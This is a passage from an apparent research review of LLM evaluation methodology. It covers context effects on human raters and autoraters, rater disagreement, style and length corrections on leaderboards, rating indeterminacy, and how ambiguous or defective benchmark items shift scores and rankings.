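| | Raters only | 33 to 45, 12 ties | 46.65% to 52.91% |
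| | Raters and models | 43 to 30, 14 ties | 63.89% to 35.93% |

Malaviya and colleagues emphasise that the result for GPT-4o reversed. Autoraters preferred Gemini by 14 points when neither the raters nor the models had context, and GPT-4o by 36 points when both did. That comparison changes what the raters know and what the models write at the same time.

The "raters only" condition isolates the effect of giving raters the context, because the models still answer the bare query. The autoraters' preferred model changed in all three pairs. Claude had originally led Llama by only a handful of queries, so that pair went from about level to a 10-point lead for Llama, but the other two were clear reversals. The human raters' preferred model did not change in any pair.

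When the models also received the context, people's preferences reversed in two pairs, towards GPT-4o and Gemma. The autoraters now favoured the first model in every pair. For Claude and Gemma, this restored the order the autoraters had given without any context, so comparing only the first and last conditions would miss two of their three reversals.

Context also affected ties differently for autoraters and people. Autoraters called 6% to 8% of items ties without context and fewer than 1% with it. People declared more ties in two of the three pairs once they had context, and in all three once the models being compared had it too. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people see no reason to choose when both responses suit the user, while autoraters go through the requirements and choose based on small differences.

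Context sometimes affects human raters more than autoraters. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) reports that context, such as a name brand, raised people's creativity ratings but barely changed those of language models. This may be because autoraters respond strongly to context when the prompt tells them to check it, but can ignore it otherwise.

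### What 80 or 90 items can show

The human results come from 80 to 93 items per cell, so their uncertainty matters. Write p₁ and p₂ for the shares of items won by each model, and n for the number of items. The first model's lead is p₁ − p₂, and its standard error is

SE = √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n).

Without context, GPT-4o's lead over Gemini is (33 − 40)/82, or −8.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 10.4, so people's preference for Gemini is indistinguishable from chance. When both raters and models have the context, GPT-4o's lead is (48 − 30)/91, or 19.8 points, with a standard error of 9.5. The change is 28.3 points, which is 2.0 standard errors if the two samples are independent, since the standard error of the change is then √(10.4² + 9.5²), or 14.1 points.

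Gemma's lead over Jamba rose by 30.2 points, with a standard error of 14.2. Both reversals are just statistically significant by the usual test. If the same queries appeared in both conditions, as the design suggests, the true standard errors may be somewhat smaller.

People's apparent steadiness in the "raters only" condition is equally uncertain. The next table compares how the first model's lead changed when raters received context but the responses stayed the same.

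| Pair | Change among people | Standard error | Change among autoraters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | −1 | 14 | +22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | −12 | 15 | −10 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | +2 | 14 | −22 |

In each pair, the autoraters' change is within two standard errors of the people's. Averaged over the pairs, people moved about 3 points in the autoraters' direction, with a standard error of about 8, while the autoraters moved 18. This hints that context alone affects people less, but people could have reacted nearly as strongly without the experiment detecting it. With 400 items per pair, the standard error for each pair would have been about 7 points, small enough to show whether people reacted less than the autoraters for the two larger shifts.

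The autoraters' verdicts cover up to 1,881 queries, and the standard error of a lead is only about 2 points. Their weakness is bias, which more queries would not reduce.

### Adapting to a user is a different test

Models that receive context have to follow about nine requirements in one response. This tests how well they adapt to a user, whereas the ordinary condition tests how good their default response is. Models can rank differently on the two, so the GPT-4o reversal doesn't show that the original ranking mismeasured default responses. The "raters only" condition is a better test of that, and people and autoraters disagreed in that condition.

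The way the team made the contexts may also have helped some models. GPT-4o picked every answer, and both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote some of the questions. Malaviya and colleagues didn't let a model judge its own responses, but a model could still help describe the user it would then write for. This can't fully explain the gains, since Gemma gained too and had written none of the contexts.

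Even a single model can adapt unevenly to context. In a separate test, Malaviya and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same queries but varied one attribute, such as whether the user was a beginner or an expert, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each response from 1 to 5. The ratings varied most when the attribute was length or level of detail, so GPT-4o met some requests for brevity or depth much better than others.

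Real conversations also contain context, which benchmarks often discard by sending the model only the last message. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) estimates that removing the earlier messages materially changes a model's answer in 44.7% of cases, as judged by another model. Scores on such benchmarks would therefore often be based on answers materially different from the ones users would have received.

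### Whom the default answers suit

Malaviya and colleagues tested which users a model's answers suit when it receives only a query. They listed twelve user attributes, including age, income, culture and expertise, and selected up to 1,000 queries for each. GPT-4o answered the queries without context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant each answer would be to users with each value of the attribute, such as low, middle or high income.

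Ratings were highest for people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, young and middle-aged adults, and people with a basic understanding of the topic. The paper describes this as a possible bias towards WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) users.

The evidence consists of Gemini's ratings of another model's answers. People also rated the answers to 75 queries, 25 for each of three attributes, and their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. A correlation of 0.28 means that one set of ratings accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other, so the human ratings give very little support to the claim about income. Gemini's ratings may reflect built-in assumptions about what poorer users want. According to the paper, stronger correlations would be needed to support the conclusion.

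Researchers can avoid this difficulty by counting the assumptions a model makes instead of rating whom its answer suits. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 prompts about public rules that named no country, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". Seven models answered each prompt in English and in Chinese under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator then recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers used.

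When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts used American rules, and 53.3% of the responses to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. All seven models, four American and three Chinese, showed this pattern. Without that demand, responses to English prompts often compared several countries or stayed general. The default therefore depends partly on the instructions, and it follows the language of the query rather than always favouring the West. A Chinese speaker living in Germany could get the wrong country's rules whether they asked in English or Chinese.

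Other studies mostly got similar results. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that models gave financial facts in US dollars about 80% of the time and in the local currency about 17% of the time, but mostly followed the local convention for lengths and weights. In *LUCid* (2026), models without information about the user gave mostly American or Western answers to questions that depended on location, usually without mentioning the assumption.

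*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) compared models' ordinary responses with their responses when told to take on a particular identity. The ordinary responses were closest to the ones for middle-aged, non-disabled, native-born and white identities. The study measured how similar the texts were, so it shows which identities changed the wording least, not which people the answers served best.

*Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), which applied a similar measure to metaphors for ideas such as time, death and freedom, is an exception. The default was sometimes closest to the American version, but for success and freedom it was sometimes closer to another culture's. The evidence for the bias is strongest for facts that differ by country, such as currencies and laws, and much weaker for tone or outlook.

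### Later experiments with context

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 apply the idea to newer models, but none repeats the original comparison with a larger group of human raters.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) applied the "raters only" design to advice about health and money. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions that anyone might ask. OpenAI's o3 then scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, both with and without a user profile written by people with professional experience in the field. For highly vulnerable users, such as those with heavy debts and little support, the profile lowered the average score from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities, the score stayed the same or rose slightly.

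Unlike the earlier study, this one required the same scoring steps in both of o3's prompts, so a new checking procedure can't explain the drop. But no experts checked o3's scores, and the study measured how high the scores were, not how well raters agreed.

Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five facts about the user to the query. The safety score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, which was about a point below the score o3 gave when it rated without seeing a user profile. Even when users include several relevant facts, a rater that sees their profile may therefore judge the advice less safe than a rater that doesn't.

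*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) took its context from real users, whereas both studies above invented theirs. People in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories, and a language model extracted lasting facts about each person's health and circumstances from their earlier conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 5,657 health conversations with and without those facts, using scales adapted from Kempermann and colleagues.

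When raters had the missing context, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. About one in four conversations that had seemed low-risk were now rated high-risk. The share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 points, because exercise or fasting that is harmless for most people can be dangerous after surgery or for someone with an eating disorder.

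An inconsistent judge would change some ratings even if the context were irrelevant, but it would move similar numbers of conversations in both directions. In India, the published rates imply that about 18% of conversations moved into the high-risk group and only 3% moved out, a difference that inconsistency can't explain. It could also arise if the judge gives higher risk ratings whenever it sees a list of illnesses, whether or not they are relevant. Scoring each conversation with another user's history would test this.

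The closest evidence is mildly reassuring. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave safety judges irrelevant information and found that most judges' accuracy hardly changed. Relevant explanations helped the judges on one set of prompts and had no significant effect on another. A stranger's medical history, which the paper did not test, might be harder to ignore.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) compared models on 100 short programming problems in *From Feelings to Metrics*. They described four kinds of user, from a beginner to an advanced developer. The models answered the original problem, a neutral rewording, or a version rewritten to suit the user. Autoraters then judged pairs of solutions from each user's point of view, but if only one solution was correct, it won automatically. The table gives GPT-5.1's win rates for two of the users.

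| Opponent | Prompt | Beginner | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original | 3% | 91% |
| | Neutral rewording | 6% | 93% |
| | Rewritten for the user | 77% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Original | 9% | 88% |
| | Neutral rewording | 8% | 95% |
| | Rewritten for the user | 94% | 82% |

The rows for the original prompts are another "raters only" test. The solutions were the same for both users, yet GPT-5.1 almost always lost when the judges rated for a beginner and usually won when they rated for an expert. Its solutions tended to be brief, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. Once the prompt showed that the reader was a beginner, GPT-5.1 adapted and won most comparisons. Neutral rewordings barely changed the results, so the shift came from the information about the user or from other features of the longer prompts.

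Itzhak and colleagues also had six graduate students judge 32 comparisons. On the 24 with original prompts, the students' preferences matched the autoraters' 89% of the time. This is some evidence that people also change their verdicts when they know who the reader is, which Malaviya and colleagues' human samples were too small to establish. But the students saw only shorter solutions on which at least two autoraters had agreed, so 89% probably overstates how often they would agree with the autoraters on ordinary items. Agreement was lower on the eight comparisons with rewritten prompts, and Itzhak and colleagues call that result inconclusive.

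## Disagreement between raters on subjective and open-ended questions

Even when Malaviya and colleagues gave both raters and models the context that the questions lacked, all three raters agreed on only about a third of the items. Some of this disagreement is probably a matter of taste. Two people can understand "Write a metaphor involving time" in the same way, but one may enjoy a comparison with a river that the other finds stale. If both are judging by their own taste, more detail about the request won't make them agree.

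### Why verdicts split

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) showed raters two replies to a request for a Google ad of two sentences, each at most 30 characters long. Every line in both replies is too long, but the second reply comes much closer, with lines of 39 and 33 characters. A rater who didn't count the characters might choose the first reply for its fuller sales pitch. Of two raters who did count, one might choose the second reply and the other might still prefer the first because they care more about the pitch. The rater who didn't count was careless, while the other two noticed the same facts and weighed them differently.

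The table shows the pattern that each cause of disagreement should produce.

| Cause | The same person rates again | Raters learn more | Reasons raters give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or guessing | The verdict often changes | Little changes | Thin, or wrong about the response |
| Missing context | The verdict mostly stays | Verdicts converge once raters know who is asking | They assume different users |
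| Vague grading rules | The verdict mostly stays | Verdicts converge once the rules are clear | They define a criterion differently |
| Different tastes | The verdict mostly stays | Verdicts stay split | They weigh the same features differently |

Repeated ratings separate guessing from the other causes. Suppose rater i chooses response X with probability pᵢ each time they see a pair. On average, people agree with their own earlier verdict more often than with a stranger's, and the gap is

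self-agreement − agreement with others = 2 × Var(pᵢ).

If everyone guesses, each pᵢ is 0.5, and raters agree with themselves and with each other 50% of the time. If half the raters choose X 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, raters repeat their own verdict 82% of the time but still agree with a random other rater only 50% of the time. Both cases would produce an even split, so a researcher can't tell them apart if each person rates one item once, even with hundreds of raters.

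A rater who always picks the first response is perfectly consistent, so researchers should also swap the order of the responses. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) did this with autoraters, which gave the same verdict on overall quality in both orders for 70.3% of comparisons. In most of the others, they picked the same position both times, usually the first, and so favoured a different response each time.

Asking raters for their reasons, or for a separate verdict on each quality, helps identify differences in taste. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports on 21 cases chosen because people disagreed. Seven raters agreed 57.6% of the time on the overall verdict but 92.8% on single attributes, which suggests that they mostly saw the same things and weighed them differently. But an average over attributes can hide real disputes. When language models chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on harmfulness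 and only 64.2% on factual accuracy. A dispute about accuracy isn't a matter of taste, and raters will easily agree about harm if neither response is harmful.

Disagreement caused by vague grading rules can also be mistaken for a difference in taste. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and language models judged whether a research question in astronomy had been "substantially resolved". The paper attributes part of their disagreement to how sceptical each reader was, which the written instructions didn't specify. Clearer instructions might settle such disagreements.

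### A large collection of open-ended queries

Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 short English messages to GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o sorted the usable ones into 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed-ended queries. The open-ended share, 75%, is close to the 76.17% in Malaviya and colleagues' sample. Because GPT-4o also reworded unclear queries, the resulting collection, Infinity-Chat, is a poor guide to how often users write ambiguous queries, though it is well suited to studying taste.

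Three people checked each of 100 queries, and a majority judged 89 of them open-ended. They disagreed more about how open the queries were. For one query, two people thought there were more than 20 reasonable answers and the third thought there were fewer than three.

GPT-4o then gave each query one or more categories.

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Creative content | 58.0% |
| A particular genre, such as tweets or a play script | 38.5% |
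| Explaining a concept | 23.6% |
| Learning a skill | 23.5% |
| Analysis and interpretation | 22.6% |
| Hypothetical scenarios | 22.2% |
| Solving a problem | 19.3% |
| Brainstorming | 15.2% |
| Recommendations | 11.0% |
| Abstract questions | 10.0% |
| Seven other types | 2.2% to 4.1% each |

Controversial and value-laden questions are among the seven small types and together make up at most 4.8%, well below the 18.69% of chat queries that GPT-4o labelled subjective in Malaviya and colleagues' study. The small shares are rough, since people agreed with GPT-4o's categories only about 75% of the time. Raters' tastes can matter for far more queries than these, because raters will have opinions about a poem or a joke even when the user who requested it wasn't asking for an opinion.

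For 50 of the queries, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings of each of 15 responses, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also had 25 people compare each of 10 pairs of responses per query. In total, 2,296 people provided 31,250 ratings and comparisons. Most preference datasets have about three ratings per item, which is too few to show how divided people are. Three raters split two to one 27% of the time even when 90% of people prefer the same response, and 75% of the time when people are evenly divided.

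Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of raters who chose option k. Entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and 2.32 when 25 people spread evenly over five options. Most pairs were towards the high end. Part of this comes from the scale, because a rater who finds a response "much better" and one who finds it "slightly better" count as disagreeing even though they chose the same winner. Some of it may also be guessing. The instructions told unsure raters to follow their intuition, and the study has no repeated ratings by one person to show how often they did.

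Raters might also disagree because the two responses are nearly the same. The Artificial Hivemind paper is best known for its claim that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended queries. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the evidence for this claim. Among pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the original paper's threshold for similarity. High similarity scores therefore don't show that the raters were choosing between near copies. The critique doesn't challenge the human ratings.

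### How well autoraters match divided people

Jiang and colleagues compared the average human score for each of the 750 responses with scores from the autoraters GPT-4o and Prometheus, a family of models trained to judge text. The average rank correlation was 0.305, where 1 would mean that autoraters and people ranked the responses in the same order. They report that autoraters agree less with people on responses that people rate differently from one another. The table gives the correlation for the most disputed responses under five measures of disagreement.

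| Measure of disagreement | Top 120 | Top 60 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over five labels | 0.287 | 0.276 | 0.070 |
| Entropy over three grouped labels | 0.247 | 0.121 | 0.139 |
| Share of rater pairs who differ | 0.295 | 0.216 | 0.103 |
| Share of raters outside the largest group | 0.338 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Fleiss' kappa for a single item | 0.278 | 0.326 | 0.316 |

The last row probably measures nothing, though it seems to contradict the others. Fleiss' kappa compares raters' actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance. If chance agreement is calculated from only the item being scored, kappa always equals −1/(n − 1), which is −1/24 for 25 raters, whatever they chose. Ranking responses by this constant would be arbitrary, which would explain why the correlation stays near 0.305.

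In the other rows the correlation changes little for the top 120. For the top 60 it is clearly lower by two of the four measures, and for the top 30 it is well below 0.305 by all four. But a correlation has a standard error of about 0.13 with 60 responses and 0.18 with 30, so even the largest falls, to 0.121 and 0.070, could be chance. Some fall is also likely because a response with widely spread ratings can't have an average near 1 or 5, so the averages in the disputed group lie closer together and are harder to put in order. If their spread were half as wide, an equally good autorater's correlation would fall from 0.305 to about 0.16. The data are therefore weak evidence that autoraters judge disputed responses worse than others.

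*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found a smaller effect. Five people rated each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. An autorater's binary verdicts scored 0.80 against the most common human label when three or four people agreed, and 0.755 when only two did.

Comparisons of this kind can also make autoraters look better than they are. Suppose any two people's scores correlate at 0.5. One person's scores will then correlate at 0.63 with the average of four others, because averaging removes some of the noise. An autorater that correlates at 0.6 with that average seems better than a person if it is compared with the 0.5 between two people, even though a person would reach 0.63 on the same test. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) held people and autoraters to the same standard on three benchmarks, including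 one of code summaries. Autoraters had often appeared to equal or surpass people, but under the same standard people did better overall on all three.

Agreement between autoraters is no substitute for agreement with human readers. In the astronomy study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60. That was three times the kappa between the two human readers. But the five models' kappas with one of those readers were only 0.17 to 0.26.

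### When several verdicts are reasonable

A single rater may also find more than one verdict defensible. A rater asked whether a comment is toxic may think yes and no are both reasonable, depending on how strictly they interpret the word, but have to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They examine how it affects the usual way of choosing an autorater, which is to pick the one whose verdicts best match people's.

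Let S be a rater's response set, meaning all the verdicts they consider reasonable, and O the one they give when forced to choose. For a yes-or-no question,

P(yes ∈ S) = P(O = yes) + β × P(O = no),

where β is the share of those answering no who would also have accepted yes. An ordinary rating form records O but gives no information about β. If 30% of people answer yes, the share who would accept yes could be anything from 30% to 100%.

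Suppose ten people judge whether a comment is toxic, and two autoraters judge it ten times each.

| Rater | Only yes | Only no | Either | Says yes when forced | Accepts yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Autorater A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Autorater B | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Autorater A has the same response sets as the people. But when its response set contains both verdicts, it usually outputs yes, while people usually answer no. Autorater B matches the people's forced answers exactly, so a standard comparison would select B. If a website hides any comment that at least half of raters would accept as toxic, then by the human response sets it should hide this one. It would do so if it used autorater A, but not if it used B.

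Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing response sets directly. For each verdict, they square the difference in the share accepting it, then add the squares. The total is 0 for A and (0.6 − 0.3)² + (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.10 for B, so A now looks better.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They found that autoraters selected with forced-choice comparisons performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In a task about the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

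These results depend on an assumption about how often human raters would accept a second verdict, which the study did not measure. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the team simulated human response sets with different values of β, using the range they had measured in autoraters. When β was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets. Researchers could find out how often real raters would accept a second verdict at little expense. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was almost as good as having response sets for all of them. Guerdan and colleagues also suggest the simpler remedy of adding a "maybe" or "tie" option and telling raters exactly when to use it.

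### Two audiences on one leaderboard

Suppose 60% of a leaderboard's visitors are beginners, who prefer model A in 70% of comparisons, and 40% are experts, who prefer model B in 80%. Model A's win rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%, so the leaderboard shows a tie even though each group has a clear preference. With the same models, A would lead with 55% if beginners made up 70% of visitors, and B would lead with 55% if they made up half. Itzhak and colleagues' autoraters showed a similar reversal when they judged identical code for a beginner and then for an advanced developer.

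Taking a majority vote on each item hides even more of the disagreement. If 60% of people prefer A's response on every item, counting all the votes gives A a win rate of 60%. If three people rate each item and only the majority verdict counts, the win rate rises to about 65%, and with 25 raters it rises to 85%. Hiring more raters makes the majority verdict more reliable, but the win rate then reflects less of the 40% who disagree with it.

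### Length and formatting

Presentation is a matter of taste that affects rankings directly. *RSI Arena* (2026) found that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, and it corrects for this in the same way as Arena.ai, the successor to Chatbot Arena. The correction adds a style term to the usual model of votes:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ·z).

r_A and r_B are the models' ratings, and σ is the logistic function. The vector z holds the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages, and γ holds the weight of each, estimated from the votes. The corrected ranking uses only r. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, the terms in brackets must add up to 0.41. If the style term γ·z is 0.6, then r_A − r_B is −0.19, and B ranks higher despite losing most of the votes. Arena.ai has shown the corrected ranking by default since May 2025.

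It is less clear that the correction improves rankings. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) tested it on Compar:IA, a French leaderboard that also corrects for style by default. The corrected order better fits the expectation that GPT-5.3 would lead and Mistral Medium would not, but the paper notes that such expectations are not an independent test. Correcting for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with each of seven capability benchmarks that don't use arena votes. These differences may be due to chance, but more capable models may also format their answers better, in which case the correction removes part of a real difference between models.

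Autoraters differ from people in how much they favour longer responses. *PRIMEAPE* found that GPT-4o mini favoured them by 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models favoured them slightly less. Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark that uses an autorater, therefore includes an optional length correction. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), this correction lowered one model's score on hard prompts from 20.40 to 17.30.

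*SocialArena* (2026) instead changed what raters do, giving them detailed criteria for judging role-play and requiring a reason for each verdict. The longer response won only 51.05% of comparisons. However, the responses were short and their lengths differed by a median of three tokens (word fragments), so length had little chance to affect the verdicts. The result is therefore weak evidence of how detailed criteria would work on ordinary chat queries.

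### Averaging the disagreement or reporting it

Researchers who use majority labels or averages treat disagreement as noise around a correct verdict. If raters make independent mistakes, averaging cancels many of them, and quadrupling the number of raters halves the standard error. A developer who can release only one default model also needs a way to turn many opinions into one decision.

The opposing view is that averaging can destroy information. If half of raters score a response 1 and half score it 5, the average is 3, a score none of them gave. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) traces this view to CrowdTruth, a 2015 project in which Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty treated disagreement as a possible sign of different interpretations, and to 2022 work in which Aida Davani and colleagues showed that majority voting can erase differences between annotators. The 2026 paper extends the argument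 to experts, whose disagreements are harder to blame on carelessness.

Averaging ratings works when disagreement comes from careless mistakes, but it fails when groups of users want different things. In most benchmarks, each person rates an item only once, so developers can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from each source. Publishing every rating, with an anonymous code for each rater, would let others look for groups that consistently disagree. This would take little extra work, and anyone could still compute an average.

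The number of raters is a harder constraint. *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of how people and models judge speech, describes a problem with panels of three. Researchers often measure human agreement by comparing each rater with the majority of the others, but removing one majority voter from a two-to-one split leaves a tie, which makes the estimate much too low. Keeping that rater in makes it slightly too high, because the rater helped decide the majority. The study had 20 raters for a few items, which largely avoids the problem, but those items were too few to represent the whole test. It also cautions that measured disagreement doesn't excuse a model's errors or prove that people could never agree.

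Autoraters can supply a distribution of scores without extra raters, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the mean of this distribution consistently predicted human preferences better than the single most likely score. An autorater that gives a response a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 1 would ordinarily report 4, the same score it would report for a response it was certain deserved a 4. The mean would be 2.65 for the first response and 4 for the second. But these probabilities describe one model's uncertainty, which can be low even when people are evenly divided about a response.

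## What unclear questions do to scores and rankings

One formula connects the share of defective items in a benchmark with a model's score on it. Write u for that share, a for the model's accuracy on the sound items, and g for the share of defective items it passes. Then

score = (1 − u) × a + u × g.

Suppose 10% of the items are defective, and a model gets 90% of the sound items right but 50% of the defective ones. Its score is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%, or 86%. If it did as well on the defective items as on the sound ones, it would score 90%, so the defects lower its score by four points. In general, they lower the score by u × (a − g), where u is the share of items that are defective, a is the model's accuracy on sound items, and g is its accuracy on defective ones.

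### When the order of models changes

Defective items lower every model's score by the same number of points only if the gap between accuracy on sound items and accuracy on defective items is the same for every model. If all models pass the same share of the defective items, stronger models lose more points than weaker ones. Each lead then shrinks to (1 − u) times its size on the sound items, where u is the share of items that are defective, but the order of the models stays the same.

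The order changes when the weaker model does much better on the defective items. If model A leads model B by d points on the sound items, B overtakes it when

g(B) − g(A) > d × (1 − u) / u.

If the share of defective items, u, is 5%, B can overcome a one-point deficit on the sound items only if its pass rate on the defective items is more than 19 points higher than A's. Because pass rates can't differ by more than 100 points, defects can reverse a lead of at most u/(1 − u), which is about 5 points if 5% of the items are defective and 43 points if 30% are.

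Correcting many faulty questions in a benchmark can leave its ranking of models unchanged. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected many of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. On the text-only questions, the scores of seven models rose by 7.8 to 11.5 points, and no model overtook another. On the corrected questions alone, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. Dividing the first rise by the second gives the share of questions that were corrected, about 26% for most of the models. The faults were more often in the answers than in the questions, so the 26% is not an estimate of how many questions were unclear.

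### Small leads near the top

Defective items matter more as scores rise, because the gaps between models shrink while the defective items remain. If 5% of a benchmark's items are defective, they can't reverse the order of two models that get 70% and 60% of the sound items right, but they can easily reverse the order of two that get 99% and 98% right.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark at this stage, in which models choose which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. After lexicographers reviewed the suspicious items, the team changed 211 answers and removed 56 items. The best model scored 95.6% on the corrected version, and the top three model families were statistically tied. The three lexicographers agreed only moderately on the hard items (a kappa of 0.54), so some of the models' remaining errors may be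 defensible answers.

If a ranking was mostly chance to begin with, a change in its order is weak evidence that defects in the benchmark mattered. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, compared the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified before and after applying a stricter set of tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Of the 18 pairs of adjacent agents whose original scores differed, 8 switched order under the stricter tests. But removing the same share of passes at random also switched about 8. Adjacent agents were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, a difference far too small to measure with 500 tasks.

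The stricter tests did shrink the group of agents statistically tied with the leader, from 23 to five. The problem here was lenient tests rather than unclear questions, but in both cases a claim that cleaning a benchmark changed its ranking needs a comparison with removing questions at random, like the one Balepur and colleagues made for badly written exam questions.

### A ceiling for Google queries

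AmbigQA's development set gives a rough idea of how well a model could do if it knew everything except which reading the answer key follows. Suppose the key holds only one of the answers that the workers found and the model picks evenly among them. With the shares of questions that had one, two, three, and four or more answers, its expected score is

0.49 × 1 + 0.23 × 1/2 + 0.14 × 1/3 + 0.13 × 1/4 = 0.684.

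So it would score at most about 68%, and slightly less if some questions in the last group have more than four answers. The published shares add up to only 99%, so the result could be off by up to a point. The same calculation gives 65% for the test set and 72% for the training set.

These figures hold only if every answer the workers found is a real alternative. Under Lee and colleagues' stricter standard, about 34% of the development questions would be ambiguous instead of 51%, and the ceiling would be about 79%.

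They also assume one answer per key. If a key accepts m of k plausible answers, the chance of matching it is m/k, so accepting more answers raises the ceiling. If every ambiguous question had two accepted answers, the ceiling would be 88%. NQ-Open's keys accept 1.2 different answers on average. If all the extra answers belonged to ambiguous questions and were spread evenly among them, each would have about 1.4 accepted answers and the ceiling would be 76%.

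The least realistic assumption is that the model picks evenly. Even with 1.4 answers per key, a fully informed model that picked this way would pass only 54% of the ambiguous questions. In Su and Cardie's test, GPT-4o was far from fully informed, getting only 67.5% of the unambiguous questions right, yet it passed 53.4% of the ambiguous ones. It seems to choose the key's reading much more often than chance. Real models can therefore score above the 68% expected from knowledge alone under these assumptions, but only by guessing which answer is in the key.

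### Two models that know the same things

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions, half of them ambiguous. Each model can answer 90% of the questions correctly under every reading, and the rest under none. On ambiguous questions, model A uses the annotator's reading 80% of the time and model B uses it 60% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to 500 clear questions | 450 | 450 |
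| Right answers to 500 ambiguous questions | 360 | 270 |
| Score | 81% | 72% |
| Score if the key accepted any valid answer | 90% | 90% |

None of the nine-point gap comes from differences in knowledge. If only 5% of the questions were ambiguous, the gap would be 0.9 points, still more than the typical gap between adjacent entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

What the gap measures depends on how the annotators chose their readings. If they chose what most users mean, model A is better at predicting what users mean, which is useful. If they took the first answer they found on a Wikipedia page, model A may just be lucky, or may have learned the annotators' habits from similar data. Coding tests can depend on an even more arbitrary choice. The pylint task's tests import a function that the task doesn't name, though OpenAI acknowledges that some models might add it anyway.

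People have such habits too. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) asked people to label sentences X or Y after seeing two labelled examples that fitted two different rules equally well. People generally got about half of the labels right, as expected from guessing. But when the intended rule was whether the sentence contained a negation, they got every label right, perhaps because a negation stands out to readers. A test that used only this rule would have given them a perfect score, even though the examples didn't show which rule was intended.

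### Construct validity

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, to assess the benchmarks' construct validity (how well a score measures the intended ability). They recommend, among other things, that benchmark designers "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". They warn that a task may contain unmeasured subtasks that affect the score, such as following a strict output format. In a test of factual knowledge, guessing how the annotator read an unclear question is one such subtask.

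They advise testing such subtasks separately and checking whether models fail more because of the subtasks than because they lack the intended ability. Few papers provide enough information for readers to do this. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In 81.3%, scoring relied at least partly on exact matching with a reference answer, which is especially likely to penalize answers based on a second reading of the question.

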